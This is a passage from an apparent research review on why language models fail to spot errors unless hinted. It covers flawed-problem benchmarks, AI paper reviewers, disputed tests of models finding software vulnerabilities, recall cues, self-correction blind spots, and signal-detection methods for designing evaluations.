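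Direct contradictions between two premises were the easiest flaws for models to point out unprompted. Models did worst when Li and colleagues asked them to finish a partial solution that contained a mistake. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 had to continue a calculation that gave 20% of $75 as $30. It used the right figure, $15, and reached the right total without mentioning the mistake. Flaws were also harder to catch in harder mathematics. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3 pointed them out unprompted fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

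PCBench includes a sound version of every problem, but the researchers never paired the sound versions with the instruction to check for errors. The study therefore can't show how many sound problems the models would have rejected with that instruction.

In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models an equal mix of flawed and sound questions, without instructing them to look for errors. The flawed questions average 27 tokens, and one asks which Shakespeare play ends with Frodo Baggins throwing the One Ring into Mount Doom.

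The average F1 score for detecting that a question was flawed was 47 out of 100, and the best model, Claude 3.5, scored 64. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of a model's error reports that are correct. A model that called every question flawed would have scored about 67, because it would catch every error and half of its reports would be correct (2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5).

That comparison also makes the effect of hints harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 42 with the question alone and 73 after seeing one worked example of how to handle a flawed question. Most of that improvement could have come from objecting to nearly every question. With three examples it scored 82, which required distinguishing flawed questions from sound ones to some extent. A worked example is also a stronger hint than a request to check, because it shows the model what an error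 looks like and how to respond to it.

Some misses in this test are not failures. GPT-4o scored 73 on factual errors but only 6.5 on language errors, which include questions such as "Whear can I find the histori of the renowns Renaissance art?" Most people who type that would rather get an answer than have their spelling corrected.

### Why asking for a check helped in one study of papers and not another

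The large gains on PCBench could be peculiar to short problems, but the gain that Alharbi found with full papers in August 2026, from 12.1% to 22.2%, is clear too. The added instruction helped both models, whether or not they could see the figures:

| Model and format | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
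| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

The added instruction named specific comparisons, which correspond closely to two of the three categories of error that Alharbi had planted: altered numbers and misdescribed figures. Alharbi's description of it as a one-sentence verification instruction makes it sound more general than it was.

This doesn't explain why the instruction worked better than the one in the figure study, because Zhang and colleagues also named the comparison they wanted, between each figure or table and its caption and the rest of the paper. If anything, their instruction fitted the errors in their study better, since every error involved a figure or table.

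The two results may differ less than they seem to. Detection was 1.8 times as high with the instruction in Alharbi's study and 1.6 times as high in the figure study. The second increase is based on 13 accepted reviews with the instruction and eight without it, too few to distinguish a real effect from chance. Alharbi had 36 reviews of each flawed paper under each prompt, and 145 planted errors. The figure study's data are consistent with a gain of up to nine percentage points, slightly less than the ten that Alharbi found.

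The kind of error is one likely reason for the difference, if the difference is real. Many of Alharbi's errors were contradictions between two passages of text or between the text and a table. Neither model reliably checked a claim against the figure, and both caught fewer errors when they could see the figures than when they had only the text. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had never received. A model with this weakness would gain little from an instruction to check figures.

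Poor reading of figures can't be the whole explanation. In the figure study, naming the figure helped even with conflicts that appeared only in the drawing, so the models could interpret some of these drawings once they knew which one to examine. A model told to check every figure has dozens of comparisons to make and may not make them all. An agent such as Claude Code can write scripts to make these comparisons, but a model that writes a single review has to make them as it writes. A PCBench problem has only a few sentences to compare, so asking a model to check everything works almost as well as giving it a target hint.

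Alharbi's published data don't show whether the instruction mainly improved detection of the errors it mentioned, because the results by type of error cover only the ordinary prompt. With that prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the altered numbers in text-only papers and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%, while neither model caught a single reversed trend.

It's also unclear how much of Alharbi's gain reflects greater sensitivity. The models reviewed the sound papers only with the ordinary prompt, so we don't know how many false alarms the instruction may have caused. Pixtral-Large also proposed the planted errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether each review had found the errors. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 92% of them. Proposing the errors could have made them easier for Pixtral-Large to spot, but that applies to both prompts and is unlikely to explain the difference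 between them.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

A public dispute in April 2026 was about the same distinction. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model that had found previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Testers used two of the flaws, in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, to check whether weaker models could also have found them. They reached very different conclusions, largely because they gave the models different amounts of code and different hints.

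Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which builds an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that such a system matters more than the model inside it, a conclusion that suits the company. In the FreeBSD test, eight models, most of them small or cheap, received only the function (a self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw, with some context about what the function does and which data comes from outside. Each model identified the flaw in a single reply.

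The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Fort's prompt for it mentioned a particular behaviour of the code to consider, which strongly hints at the kind of error. Even so, only one of the eight models fully explained the flaw, and another partly explained it.

Fort describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, which would start from all the code without hints. The models also had no tools and could not run anything.

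After publication, a reader gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then gave six models both versions three times each:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Recognised the repaired version as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
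| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models detected the flaw every time, but they also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. The last three models gave the same verdict on both versions, so a programmer couldn't have used the verdict to tell flawed code from repaired code. They had described the original flaw correctly, so their success wasn't pure guesswork. But much of the perfect detection rate came from a readiness to report flaws, and Fort accepts that the prompt probably encouraged this.

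Fort also tried a short, harmless program that looks as if it has a common security flaw. Most of the more than 25 models tested called it unsafe, including GPT-OSS-120b, the only model with a perfect record on the repaired function. That record was therefore not enough to establish that GPT-OSS-120b could recognise safe code in general.

### Giving the models the whole file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, published its own test of five models in *Needles and haystacks* on 17 April 2026. The models looked for two flaws, examining either the whole file containing each flaw or just the relevant function, with eight runs per model in each condition. None of the models correctly found either flaw in the whole file.

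No whole-file run on either flaw produced a complete explanation, but some identified the right function. For the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after reporting a different, incorrect flaw. For the OpenBSD flaw, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs but made it the main finding in only one.

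The models did much better on the FreeBSD flaw when they were shown only the relevant function. Four models made the right function their main finding in 2 of 32 runs with the whole file and 31 of 32 with the function alone. The second count is inflated because the models had only one function to name. The number of runs in which they also explained part of the mechanism, a stricter measure, rose from 2 to 22. These counts exclude DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's text and tables disagree about its results.

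Isolating the function helped less with the OpenBSD flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each fully explained the flaw in one of eight runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time. In one run, DeepSeek R1 mentioned every component of the flaw and then concluded the code was safe.

Semgrep attributes AISLE's success to prompts that described precisely how the flaw works. That is a reasonable criticism of the OpenBSD test, where the prompt directed the models to the relevant behaviour. It is less convincing for the FreeBSD flaw, since most of the models in Semgrep's own test recognised it from the function alone. Being given the right function seems to have helped the models more than the added context did.

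Semgrep's whole-file test also included hints. Its prompt was essentially "find the vulnerability in this file", which revealed that a flaw existed and which of the operating system's thousands of files contained it. The test didn't include repaired versions of the code, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with AISLE's.

### Scanning every file

Fort responds to the charge of hand-picking code by arguing that a program can show a model every part of the code in turn. *System Over Model* tested this with a scanner before Semgrep published its results. The scanner gives each file to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on it and then looks for flaws. The model then reviews its findings over several rounds and discards those that seem wrong.

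When the scanner examined the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs. In 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file, they correctly reported no such flaw. These results are far better than Semgrep's whole-file results, and they reverse the poor performance on repaired code in Fort's first test.

Fort's scanner and Semgrep both gave their models one file at a time, so that can't explain the difference in their results. But Fort's prompts gave more help. They contained worked examples and hinted at the kind of error by focusing on common types of flaw, including the type in question. Fort's scanner could also report many findings per file, while Semgrep gave full credit only if the right flaw was the main finding. The repeated reviews probably account for much of the improvement on repaired code.

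The scanner then went through about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD without being told which ones contained flaws. Hundreds of findings passed its own review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores more closely, with the help of AI coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. This is unprompted discovery as far as location is concerned, but the findings needed a good deal of sorting afterwards.

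The method also has a limited range. Fort expects it to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The results for known flaws don't include the OpenBSD flaw, which most of the models had failed to explain even when given the function.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside researcher's test of the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. Neither of two open-weight models reported the flaw on the first attempt. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a safety check, but found the flaw in all 17 further attempts at the same file. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw and then discarded it during its own review, but kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of that review.

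The scanner treats each file separately, so scanning one file repeatedly gives a fair estimate of how often the scanner would catch the flaw in a full scan. But the researcher knew which file to rescan only because the flaw was already public. Anyone searching for an unknown flaw would have to rescan every file and sort through the extra findings.

Those findings were mostly wrong. Gemma's first scan produced 30 reports, and when clearbluejar checked them all against the code, only one described a real defect, which was not the flaw the test was designed around. In an additional step, the model checked whether an attacker could reach the reported code, which cut the 30 reports to five that still needed checking by hand. The researcher teaches a paid course on building such systems, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

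## Why a model can recognise an error it did not find

There are at least five reasons why a hint can lead a model to recognise an error missing from its review, and each suggests a different remedy. For example, a model that never opened the right table needs a better way to search, while one that saw the conflict but left it out needs a better way to turn its notes into a review.

| Why the model missed the error | How a hint would help | What would count against this explanation |
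|---|---|---|
| It never compared the right passages | It names a passage to check | A log shows that the model did compare them, or naming the passage makes no difference |
| It had the knowledge, but nothing called it up | It brings the knowledge to bear | The model treats a false hint just like a true one |
| It had already settled on approval | It reopens the question | The model misses the error just as often before it has formed a view |
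| It noticed the error but didn't report it | It shows that the error is worth reporting | The model's working notes contain no trace of the error |
| It lacked the knowledge | It gives away the answer | The model can tell a true hint from a false one that gives away just as much |

These explanations can combine. A model might skip the right table and also lack the statistics to see what is wrong with it.

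### Not looking in the right place

Models often fail to pick the right thing to check. When Zhang and colleagues had models rank a paper's figures by how central they were, the flawed one made the top three in only 34% of runs. Naming the flawed figure helped, but most reviews still missed the conflict, so choosing the wrong thing to check can't be the only problem.

Omissions are a special case because a missing item has no location. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models reviewed answer keys with planted defects. A single reviewer caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can question only the items it can name, so it would have to produce the full list itself to be sure nothing was missing. Finding an omission therefore depends on recall as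 well as search. A reviewer of a drug trial, for instance, will notice that the side effects are missing only if it thinks of them.

### Completing an answer from its first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recall with short factual questions. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The researchers first recorded a model's answer to a question. They then asked again, but started the reply with the first token of the correct answer and had the model write the rest. They excluded one-token answers from their main results because the cue would have been the whole answer.

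With the cue, 16 older open-weight models corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors. All but the three weakest corrected 40% to 50%, regardless of size.

One objection is that the cue gives the answer away. Anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues found that a random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and that a plausible but wrong one lowered it in the models they checked. This shows that the cue has to be correct to help, but a correct cue could still help only by making the answer easier to guess.

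They then examined what two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, could produce without the cue. In about two fifths of the errors, the correct start was already among the model's likely tokens. In these cases the model only needed the cue to choose among its own candidates, and the cue corrected about half of the errors. The researchers also had the models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in the smaller model and 62% in the larger. But 16 attempts leave plenty of room for lucky guesses, and the rates for all errors were not much lower, at 59% and 47%.

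The strongest test used questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely tokens, because there the cue was most likely to act only as a clue. The researchers paired questions of the same type, such as two about cities. They ran each question once with its own correct start and once with its partner's, so the Olympics question might get "P" for Paris and then "L" for London. They compared cases where the model had assigned the two starts about the same probability. If the cue were only a clue, the model should complete "Paris" and "London" with equal confidence.

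All four models in this test changed their original answer about as often after the wrong start as after the right one, so they didn't simply reject a false hint. But they continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance, and a clue alone can't explain this preference.

The preference is modest, though. Suppose a model always prefers the correct start when it knows the answer and otherwise has no preference. Then a rate of 60% to 67% would mean it knew the answer to between a fifth and a third of these questions. For the others, the cue may well have revealed the answer. The share of answers it knew is presumably higher for the errors where the model had already considered the correct start.

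The models could rarely find the correct start on their own. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the answer it continued most confidently. One of the candidates was correct for two thirds of the questions, but the search gained little because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. It could often pick the right start over another arbitrary one, but not over its own mistake. The knowledge was available but not accessible, as with the Toronto students who remembered more words once they saw the category names.

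A failure of recall can explain only some of the errors a reviewer misses. A reviewer might not recall that a statistical test is unsuitable for small samples. But noticing that an abstract and a table give different totals doesn't require recall, because both numbers are on the page.

### Registering a requirement without applying it

Sometimes a model has all the facts in front of it and has to work out which of them matters, as in Jo's car-wash question, where the short distance distracts from the need to bring the car. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on 100 everyday scenarios with a hidden requirement of this kind. Each scenario had four versions:

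- the original
- one where the requirement no longer applied
- one that stated the requirement outright
- one with an added neutral sentence of similar length

Stating the requirement raised every model's accuracy, to between 86% and 97%, so the models could use the requirement once they had it. The neutral sentence lowered every model's accuracy, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text alone. That drop also inflates the study's main measure of how much a hint helps, which compares accuracy with the stated requirement to accuracy with the neutral sentence. Llama-4 gained 29 percentage points by this measure, but only 13 over the original question.

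Partial hints worked too. The researchers gave six of the models a series of increasingly explicit hints, from no hint to an almost full statement of the requirement. Accuracy rose with each step in every model, while irrelevant hints at the same steps left it within four points of the starting level. In most of the models, accuracy was ten points higher with the real hint than with the irrelevant ones by the second or third step.

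#### Looking inside two models

Li, Krishnan and Padman used probes to test whether two small open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, represent the requirement internally when given no hint. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something about the text from these numbers. If it succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain the relevant information. The probe correctly predicted whether the requirement applied 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

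A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe's reading was only weakly related to how strongly either model favoured the right answer (correlations of 0.13 and 0.22). The probe may also have partly learned to spot the edits, because the original scenario and the version without the requirement differ in wording.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the version of the question that stated the requirement and copied its activations at the last token in one layer. Next they ran it on the original question, replaced the activations at the same point with the copied ones, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the right answer.

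In Qwen3-14B, the transplant raised the odds of the right answer about 600-fold (6.4 nats, a logarithmic unit). It had much less effect (0.84 nats) when the requirement didn't apply, so it hadn't simply carried over an answer such as "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, the transplant had almost no effect (−0.07 nats).

The paper concludes that the models have the knowledge but don't use it in their decisions. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The transplanted activations came from a run in which the model had read the requirement, so the transplant was itself a hint. Its success in Qwen3-14B shows where the model can use a stated requirement, but only the probe suggests that the model had registered the requirement without being told. The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret, because the researchers overwrote only one layer, and they acknowledge that a larger transplant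 might work.

#### General reminders

The models seem to need more than a general reminder. The researchers tried four such reminders on ten models, including an instruction to think step by step and another to list the preconditions first. On the original questions, these raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. On the versions where the requirement didn't apply, accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average.

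With these prompts, the models mentioned the requirement in 84% to 96% of replies, often when it was irrelevant. The prompts made them more likely to mention it but no better at identifying when it mattered. Turning on a thinking mode in four models had a similar effect, and raising its limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens made little difference.

Even without the prompts, seven of the 14 models were 13 to 29 points less accurate when the requirement didn't apply. Some of their correct answers to the original questions may therefore have come from general caution.

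### Errors in a model's own answer

A model can also miss an error that it knows how to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. The model corrected the 3 when it came from the user, but when the 3 was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

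Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode on trivial questions, school mathematics with planted errors, and harder problems with genuine errors that language models had made. The study defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's).

The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28% of identical errors in its own reply.

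The error was right in front of the model, and the model had shown that it could correct the same error, so neither looking in the wrong place nor a lack of knowledge can explain why it failed to do so here. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. The word suggests that something is wrong but gives no information about what. Every answer in the test contained an error, so these results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

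Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In the usual collections of example answers, at least half of the examples contain no words such as "wait" or "however", while examples in two large collections written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these reasoning-model examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the problem probably matters less for current systems that reason before they answer.

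The models' activations also depend on whose turn an error appears in. In two small models, Tsui calculated the average difference in activations between the user's errors and the model's own, then subtracted it while the model processed its own error. This made the models correct more errors, while random changes of the same size mostly did not. "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it must work another way.

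This resembles premature closure, because the model treats an answer as finished until a prompt leads it to reconsider. But a user who writes a wrong answer implicitly asks the model to respond to it, and no such request follows the model's own reply. Some of the difference in how models handle users' errors and their own may therefore come from the task, as it did when models were asked to solve flawed mathematics problems but not to check them.

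The results are much weaker for mistakes that the models made themselves. When Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to catch. The other 90% or so are ambiguous, because a model that has made a mistake may well lack the knowledge to recognise it. Missing knowledge is therefore likely to matter more for natural mistakes than for the planted errors behind the 64.5% figure.

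The blind spot also can't explain why models miss errors in other people's papers, because Tsui's models did better when the work was someone else's.

### Reading what ought to be there

A model can miss an error in someone else's work by reading what it expects to find. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a proof with a flawed step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the flawed step with the condition that the standard argument requires, instead of the weaker one in the file, and didn't mention the change. It also wrote in these reports that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one without any.

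The model had the right file and could produce the right condition, so it probably didn't lack the knowledge. It may have recognised a familiar proof and stopped checking, which would be premature closure in the strict sense. Smyth and colleagues offer this only as an interpretation, because the model may instead have read the step correctly but left the finding out when it wrote its report. A test could make the model copy out the step word for word before judging it. If it copied the weaker condition and still approved the proof, misreading couldn't be the cause.

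The better evidence for premature closure still comes from Feng and colleagues, who showed models case reports one finding at a time. The models diagnosed more accurately when they had to wait for the decisive findings.

### Judging an answer and stating what is wrong with it

A model may also have some information that an answer is bad without being able to say why. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to answer questions, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and criticise the answer. To compare judging with criticising, they had a model write two answers and chose the better one by two methods. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to be flawed. The second used the model's criticisms, after a person (or a program, where possible) had decided which were valid.

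Selecting answers by the model's judgments gave better results than selecting them by its criticisms for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, so the judgments reflected something that the criticisms left out. The criticisms did better for addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries was about the same in larger and smaller models.

But a correct judgment doesn't prove that the model found the flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws, and mark a summary down for that reason alone. Asking this model to name the flaw would produce nothing useful, because it had recognised only the style.

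People in the same study showed a clearer gap between recognising and finding. They found 27% of the flaws that other people had hidden in summaries, and 45% when they could also see a model's criticisms. The share of their criticisms that the summaries' writers considered valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so they hadn't simply become more willing to criticise.

### Errors that never leave the notes

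A reviewer's working notes can show whether it noticed an error that its review omits. *ProReviewer* tested its AI reviewer on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The researchers then read the logs and reviews for 50 missed errors of each kind.

For conclusions, the log contained the inconsistency in 44% of the missed cases, but the review listed other weaknesses instead. In one case, the log listed a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, while the review mentioned only missing comparisons and limited tests. If the sample is typical, reporting every error in the log would have raised the detection rate for conclusions from 27% to about 59%, but it might also have filled the reviews with minor or mistaken complaints.

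In about half of the cases where the reviewer missed an error in the results, it had never checked the altered number against the table or figure. In one case, the researchers changed a table entry so that a new method no longer beat its rival, and the reviewer still logged the claimed improvement as supported.

The hardest errors to find reversed cause and effect. These made up 12 of the 50 missed cases for findings, and the reviewer touched on only three of them, all vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound reasonable, so the reviewer has to work out which one the experiment supports. Pointing to the sentence might not help a small model that can't work this out.

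### How much premature closure explains

A single reviewer can miss one error because it never checked the number, another because it couldn't follow the argument, and a third because it dropped the finding from its review. Calling all three premature closure would suggest that the reviewer only needs to keep looking, but that wouldn't help with the last two.

The evidence for each explanation comes from different tasks. The evidence that models choose poorly what to check is strongest for long papers. Failures of recall are clear for short factual questions, although some of the cues gave the answer away. The everyday scenarios show that models can use a requirement once someone states it, but it is less certain that they had registered it beforehand. *ProReviewer*'s logs directly show errors that a reviewer noticed but left out, though only for one small model.

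Premature closure best explains cases where a model commits to an answer before it has seen all the evidence and does better when it has to wait. Models' failure to point out errors in their own replies may be related. For reviews of other people's work, the most suggestive evidence of closure is that models approved the flawed proof, but this evidence consists of only a handful of reports and has more than one possible cause.

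## Evaluation designs that separate recognition from discovery

These explanations are hard to choose between, partly because few studies test the same reviewer on the same errors with and without a hint, and also on documents without errors. The drug trial report can show what such a test needs. Its abstract lists 412 patients as having completed treatment, but the numbers in its table add up to 392.

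### Building the test

The reviewer should get the complete report, with nothing to draw attention to the table. A tester who hands over only the relevant page has already done most of the search. Fort measured recognition when he gave models only the function that contained a security flaw. Even a complete paper can be too short to be representative. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers of up to 20 pages to limit costs, so their detection rates may not hold for longer ones.

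The request should ask for a review without suggesting that anything is wrong. This is difficult, since even Zhang and colleagues' instruction not to assume that the paper contained an error raises the possibility of one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. They told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and asked them to verify its claims. This is a general instruction, so the models' detection rate of about 99% doesn't measure unprompted discovery. No request is perfectly neutral, so the best wording is probably the one the reviewer will get in actual use.

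The request also shouldn't reveal how many documents are flawed. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models were told that an AI had written 20% or 80% of a set of texts, then judged whether each text was by an AI. The higher figure made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the figure. Their ability to tell the texts apart stayed about the same.

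The tester then adds one hint at a time, using the same documents. Models are easier to test this way than people because every condition can start in a fresh conversation, whereas a person who has already reviewed the report gets a second look at it along with the hint. In the unpublished study in which internists went through the same 15 cases three times, some of their improvement may have come from repetition.

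Crossing two hints means testing each alone, both together and neither, which shows whether one changes the effect of the other. In the figure study, asking for a check had an effect 5.9 percentage points lower when the prompt also named the figure, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero, so the hints may not interact. It would be more informative to cross a hint about where an error is, such as "Check the total in the table on page 11", with a hint that an error exists, such as "This report contains an error". The second hint does not help locate the error, so any gain from it would have to come from greater effort or a lower reporting threshold.

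Finally, the grader should score only the planted error. A review that never mentions the missing 20 patients fails, even if its other points about the trial are perceptive. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, paid programmers rated whether a critique of some code caught a particular bug chosen in advance. They separately rated how comprehensive the critique was and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended to be more comprehensive but also to contain more invented bugs and nitpicks, so a single quality rating would have hidden the trade-off.

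Scoring a whole review doesn't show whether it identified a particular flaw. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) broke the logic of AI papers, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. They compared reviews of the original and altered papers by overall score, share of positive comments and number of comments on the research logic. The flaws had no significant effect on these measures. This is worrying if editors rely on the scores, but a review could point out the flaw in one sentence and barely change on any of the measures.

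### Hint gain, ratio and the weakest hint that works

The hint gain subtracts the detection rate without the hint from the rate with it. It helps to divide the two rates as well:

ratio = rate without the hint ÷ rate with it

In the figure study, reviews diagnosed 20.43% of the conflicts when the prompt named the figure and 4.30% when it didn't. The gain is therefore 16.13 points and the ratio is 0.21, so reviews without the hint diagnosed about one conflict for every five diagnosed with it.

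The measures can rank models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 29 points and a ratio of 0.36, while GPT-5.4 had a gain of 19 points and a ratio of 0. The hint helped Sonnet more, but GPT-5.4 found errors only with it. A small gain can come from a reviewer that finds everything unaided or from one that finds nothing even with help. GPT-5 nano had no gain and an undefined ratio because both its detection rates were zero. Reports of a gain or a ratio should therefore include both detection rates.

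The ratio of 0.21 also applies to only one hint. With a fuller hint, the models might have recognised more than five times as many conflicts as they found.

A tester can find the weakest hint that works by trying increasingly explicit hints. In their study of everyday scenarios, Li and colleagues decided before seeing the results that a hint would count as effective if it produced accuracy more than 10 points higher than the best of three irrelevant hints at the same step. By the same margin, the request to check for contradictions fails in the figure study, and naming the figure passes. But that study compared the hints with no hint, and the true gain from naming the figure could be as small as 9 points, so even that result is not quite certain.

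The method also requires ranking hints from weak to strong. "Check the table on page 11" is weaker than "The table on page 11 is wrong", but a hint about the kind of error may be stronger or weaker than a hint about its location. A tester can compare hints of these two types without ranking them.

### Why a detection rate can mislead

Suppose a reviewer flags 20% of flawed papers and 5% of sound ones. The tester tries two hints, and each raises the detection rate to 50%. The false-alarm rate rises to 22% with hint A but stays at 5% with hint B. The hint gain is 30 points in both cases, but only hint B makes the reviewer better at telling flawed papers from sound ones.

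Signal detection theory describes the difference. It assumes that every paper gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion, which is usually greater for flawed papers, and that the reviewer reports an error when its suspicion passes a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the hit rate (the detection rate on flawed items), F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate to a z-score. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average flawed paper and the average sound one. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them, so a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to report errors.

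| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.84 − (−1.64) = 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Hint A | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 − (−0.77) = 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Hint B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 | 0.82 |

Hint B doubles the reviewer's sensitivity, while Hint A leaves it almost unchanged and lowers the threshold for reporting an error. Telling the reviewer to report errors more often might have had the same effect as Hint A.

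The threshold c also falls with hint B, although the reviewer is no more likely to object to sound papers. It falls because c is measured from the midpoint between the average suspicion raised by sound papers and by flawed ones, and the hint raises the average for flawed papers. The false-alarm rate is a simpler guide to whether the reviewer has become more inclined to object in general.

Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of flawed and sound papers, hint A raises accuracy from 57.5% to 64%, which looks like an improvement in skill. Two reviewers can also reach the same accuracy while making opposite errors. Dong and colleagues tested whether models could tell when a task required an outside tool. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over both kinds of task), but the first rarely called the tool when it should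 have, and the second often called it when it shouldn't have.

Chen and colleagues found a change almost entirely in the models' threshold for rejecting recommendations. Five models checked recommendations on 19 tasks, sometimes with an account of how the assistant had supposedly verified its choice. Without an account, the models rejected 99% of the bad recommendations and 39% of the good ones. With the most elaborate account, which included a false claim that the assistant had checked the requirement that a bad recommendation violated, they rejected 100% and 60%. The threshold c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity, d′, went from 2.42 to 2.68. A test with only bad recommendations would have missed the increase in good recommendations rejected.

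### Where the formulas need care

A few more or fewer misses could substantially change Chen and colleagues' values for d′, because the models caught nearly everything. The formula gives an infinite d′ when the hit or false-alarm rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers used a standard correction that adds half a case to the hits and one to the total. In the condition without an account, the models missed about 4 of 285 bad recommendations. If they had caught those four too, d′ would have fallen from about 3.2 without an account to 2.7 with one, instead of rising slightly. A good test therefore needs errors that the reviewer sometimes finds and sometimes misses. Litvak had to discard a first set of planted errors because the models found them too easily.

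The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among flawed papers as among sound ones. If it does, a plot of z(H) against z(F) at different thresholds is a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for language models on a test of factual knowledge. If the slope in the invented example were 0.6, lowering the threshold until F reached 22% would raise H only to about 37%. Hint A raised it to 50%, so a lower threshold would explain only part of its gain. To estimate the slope, a tester can have the reviewer rate its confidence in every complaint and then calculate H and F at several cut-offs.

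The threshold c depends on the mix of items in the test, as Dong and colleagues point out, so c is safe to compare between conditions that use the same items but not between benchmarks.

The grader must also count the same kind of response as a hit on a flawed paper and as a false alarm on a sound one. It would be unfair to count only an exact diagnosis as a hit but any complaint about a sound paper as a false alarm. For d′, the grader can record whether each review of a flawed or sound copy reports some error in the passage in question, and then record separately whether it names the right error. Chen and colleagues made this second check and found that 98.1% of the rejections of bad recommendations named the requirement that the restaurant failed.

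Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. With one review each of 100 flawed and 100 sound papers, the values of 0.80 and 1.64 in the table both have a margin of error of about ±0.5. With 31 papers of each kind, as many as in the figure study, the margin is about ±0.9, which is too wide to tell hint A from hint B with confidence.

### Controls for the hint

A hint can raise the detection rate for reasons unrelated to the information it contains. Four controls address the main ones.

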